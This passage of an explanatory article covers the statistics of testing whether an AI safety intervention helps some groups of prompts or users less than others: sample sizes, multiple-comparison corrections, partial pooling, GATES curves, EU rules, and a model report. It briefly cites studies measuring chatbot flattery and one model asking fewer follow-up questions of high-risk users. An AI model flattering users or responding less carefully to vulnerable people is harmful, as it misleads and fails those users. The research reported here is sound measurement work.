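| Show the same when a model must find the group and gets half of it wrong | 10,500 |
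| Show a rise from 30% to 32% in a random test set | 59,000 |

The figure of 10,500 prompts assumes that half of the lowest-scoring tenth are actually plain requests, which dilutes the average effect there to −5 points. Measuring an effect of that size takes 5,250 prompts, and the developer uses another 5,250 to train the model that ranks the prompts.

All these numbers assume unrelated prompts and one response per prompt from each version. More responses per prompt would lower them, and clusters of similar prompts would raise them. Kotawala also warns that it is easy to underestimate the number of prompts when using standard sample-size calculators such as G*Power or R's *pwr* package. Multiplying their per-group number by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gives about half the prompts the test needs. In one example, it gave 515 instead of 1,028.

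Testing even 10,500 prompts is feasible, since it means generating and automatically grading 21,000 responses. Recruiting that many users would be much harder. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that flags possible problems in chatbot responses, such as flattery or invented facts. The study had 45 people use ChatGPT or Claude for two weeks. The extension recorded problems without showing them in the first week and displayed the flags in the second. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behavior did not clearly change.

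A study of 45 people is too small to produce a useful curve, because the least-helped tenth would be four or five people. If the analysis uses each user's change from one week to the next, a study of this size can reliably detect an average change of about 0.4 standard deviations, but a difference between two halves of the group would have to be about 0.8, and a difference between five people and the other 40 about 1.3. The extension analyzed 6,674 responses, but more responses per person can't make up for having so few people. The study also had no comparison group, so, as Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge, changes between the weeks may not be due to the flags alone.

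### Is this just fishing for subgroups?

A developer who checks enough groups will find one that seems to do badly, and so will a critic who wants to discredit the intervention. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many findings can disappear under a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The study compared how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika responded to different kinds of user across about 47,000 turns of conversation, but it did not measure the effect of an intervention.

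Of the 518 comparisons with enough data to test, about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no real differences existed. Twelve passed a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Only five passed a stricter correction that limits the chance of any false finding.

All five were differences between kinds of conversation. For example, Character.AI unsurprisingly gave less advice in personal conversations than in conversations about coding. None involved age, gender, mental health or attachment to the chatbot. A more worrying result was that GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions when users with high psychological risk described distress caused by outside events. The gap was 27 percentage points, but it passed only the looser correction, and Chu and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

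Under the simplest strict correction, the amount of data required grows much more slowly than the number of groups tested. By Kotawala's formula, testing ten groups requires 1.7 times as much data as testing one, and testing 518 requires 2.9 times as much. Small groups, such as one in the chatbot study with only 12 conversations, are a bigger problem than the correction.

Collecting more data doesn't make it safe to search through results and report the most striking one. In simulations by Li and Imai, ordinary intervals were more likely to miss part of the curve of group effects with 2,500 units than with 100. A uniform band fixes this for the choice of percentile, but it doesn't account for an analyst who tries several graders, sets of features or models and publishes the most striking curve. The only protection against that is to write down the main analysis in advance and label everything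 else exploratory.

### Four ways to look for unequal effects

| Method | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen in advance | The developer has a few specific worries, such as one language | Misses groups nobody thought of |
| One overall test | The developer first wants to know whether effects vary at all | Doesn't identify the groups |
| Hierarchical model | There are many similar groups, some of them small | Can hide a small group that is truly different |
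| Sorted effect or GATES curve | There are thousands of units and many features | Needs the most data, and depends on the regression or the ranking |

An overall test avoids the problem of multiple comparisons because it gives a single p-value. It is good at detecting many small differences, none of which would be significant alone. But if only one of ten equally sized groups differs from the rest, the test needs about 18% more data to detect this than ten separate comparisons with a strict correction.

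A *hierarchical model* assumes that all the group effects come from a common distribution. It shrinks each group's estimate toward the average, as linear shrinkage does for single prompts, but shrinks it most when the group has little data. This is called *partial pooling*:

pooled estimate = average + w × (group's estimate − average), where w = V / (V + SE²)

A group's pooled estimate is a weighted average that gives the group's own estimate weight w = V/(V + SE²) and the average across groups weight 1 − w. V is the variance of the true effects across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose a developer tests an intervention in 20 languages. The average harm reduction is 10 points, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, so V is 16. Two languages each have an estimated harm reduction of −6 points, meaning harm increased, with standard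 errors of 2 and 8. For the first, w is 0.8 and the pooled estimate is −2.8. For the second, w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is +6.8, because a result that far from the average in so little data is probably mostly noise.

Partial pooling is a good defense against false alarms, and developers with results in many languages or subjects should probably use it more. But it can also hide the problem the developer is looking for. If the intervention really raised the risk by 10 points in the second language, that effect would be five standard deviations below the average, which is almost impossible under the usual model's assumption of a normal distribution. The developer should also publish the unpooled estimates and collect more data for any small group with a bad result. The method is also unreliable with only four or five groups, which are too few to estimate V well.

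A sensible order is to first test the groups that matter most, then run an overall test, and then draw a curve only if the effects seem to vary or the test set is large enough to make a flat curve informative.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring results by group for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions for such a system must include, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. *Annex IV* also calls for accuracy by group in the technical documentation. Both provisions concern how well a system works, not how much a safety intervention changed it, and Article 13 doesn't mention confidence intervals. Article 13 will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system,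 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 13*.

Large language models fall under separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies can show they comply by following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its *Safety and Security* chapter (2025), which covers only the most advanced models, signatories must test how well their safety measures work, including against people who try to get around them. They must also send the EU's AI Office a comparison of the risks with those measures in place and the risks when testers draw out everything the model can do. This is already close to comparing risks with and without an intervention.

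The chapter is more specific about uncertainty than about groups. It requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, and gives large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power as examples of how to show this. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty about how well their safety measures work. But the rules for evaluations don't require results by group. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Public mental health is only on a longer list of examples to consider, so a signatory might not assess responses about self-harm or delusions under the code.

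Privacy law can make it hard to study users, since the most relevant characteristics, such as mental illness, are sensitive data. Until July, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) extended this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. A developer might be able to rely on it to study whether an intervention works less well for people with a particular illness.

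### A report that a developer could publish

No rule prescribes a format for the report. Here is a short one for the four-group example. It assumes a paired test on 5,000 prompts, with one response from each version to each prompt, and a correct ranking that the developer trained on other prompts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome and sign | Harmful response, according to an automatic grader checked against human labels in each language; positive numbers mean less harm |
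| Unit and population weights | Prompts, weighted as in the test set; average also reported for real traffic |
| Features fixed in advance | Language, subject, directness of the request, number of earlier messages |
| Average harm reduction | 9.6 points (95% interval: 8.5 to 10.7); 0.5 points in real traffic |
| GATES curve by tenths, with 95% uniform band | From −10 points (−17 to −3) in the lowest tenth to 35 points (28 to 42) in the highest |
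| Null curve | Same procedure on two runs of the old version: the band includes zero in every tenth |
| Lowest and highest tenths | Less-resourced language: 100% and 0%; long conversations: 0% and 100% |
| Remaining harm | 40% in the lowest tenth, 15% in the highest, 9.8% overall |
| Needless refusals | Up 1 point on plain requests and 0.4 points overall |
| Smallest detectable effect | About 7 points within the lowest tenth |

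A developer that uses a regression on a few recorded features can replace the GATES curve with a sorted effect curve if the conditions for the uniform band hold. With either curve, it should add a table of effects for every group it examined, including those where it found no effect, so that others can calculate the average for their own mix of prompts. It could also publish the verdicts and features for each prompt but not the text, so that outsiders can redo the analysis without seeing dangerous requests.

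Readers need the smallest detectable effect to interpret a flat curve. This test would probably have missed a 3-point increase in risk in the lowest tenth. A developer with only a few hundred prompts should drop the curve and the null curve, report two or three groups chosen in advance, and keep the rest of the table.
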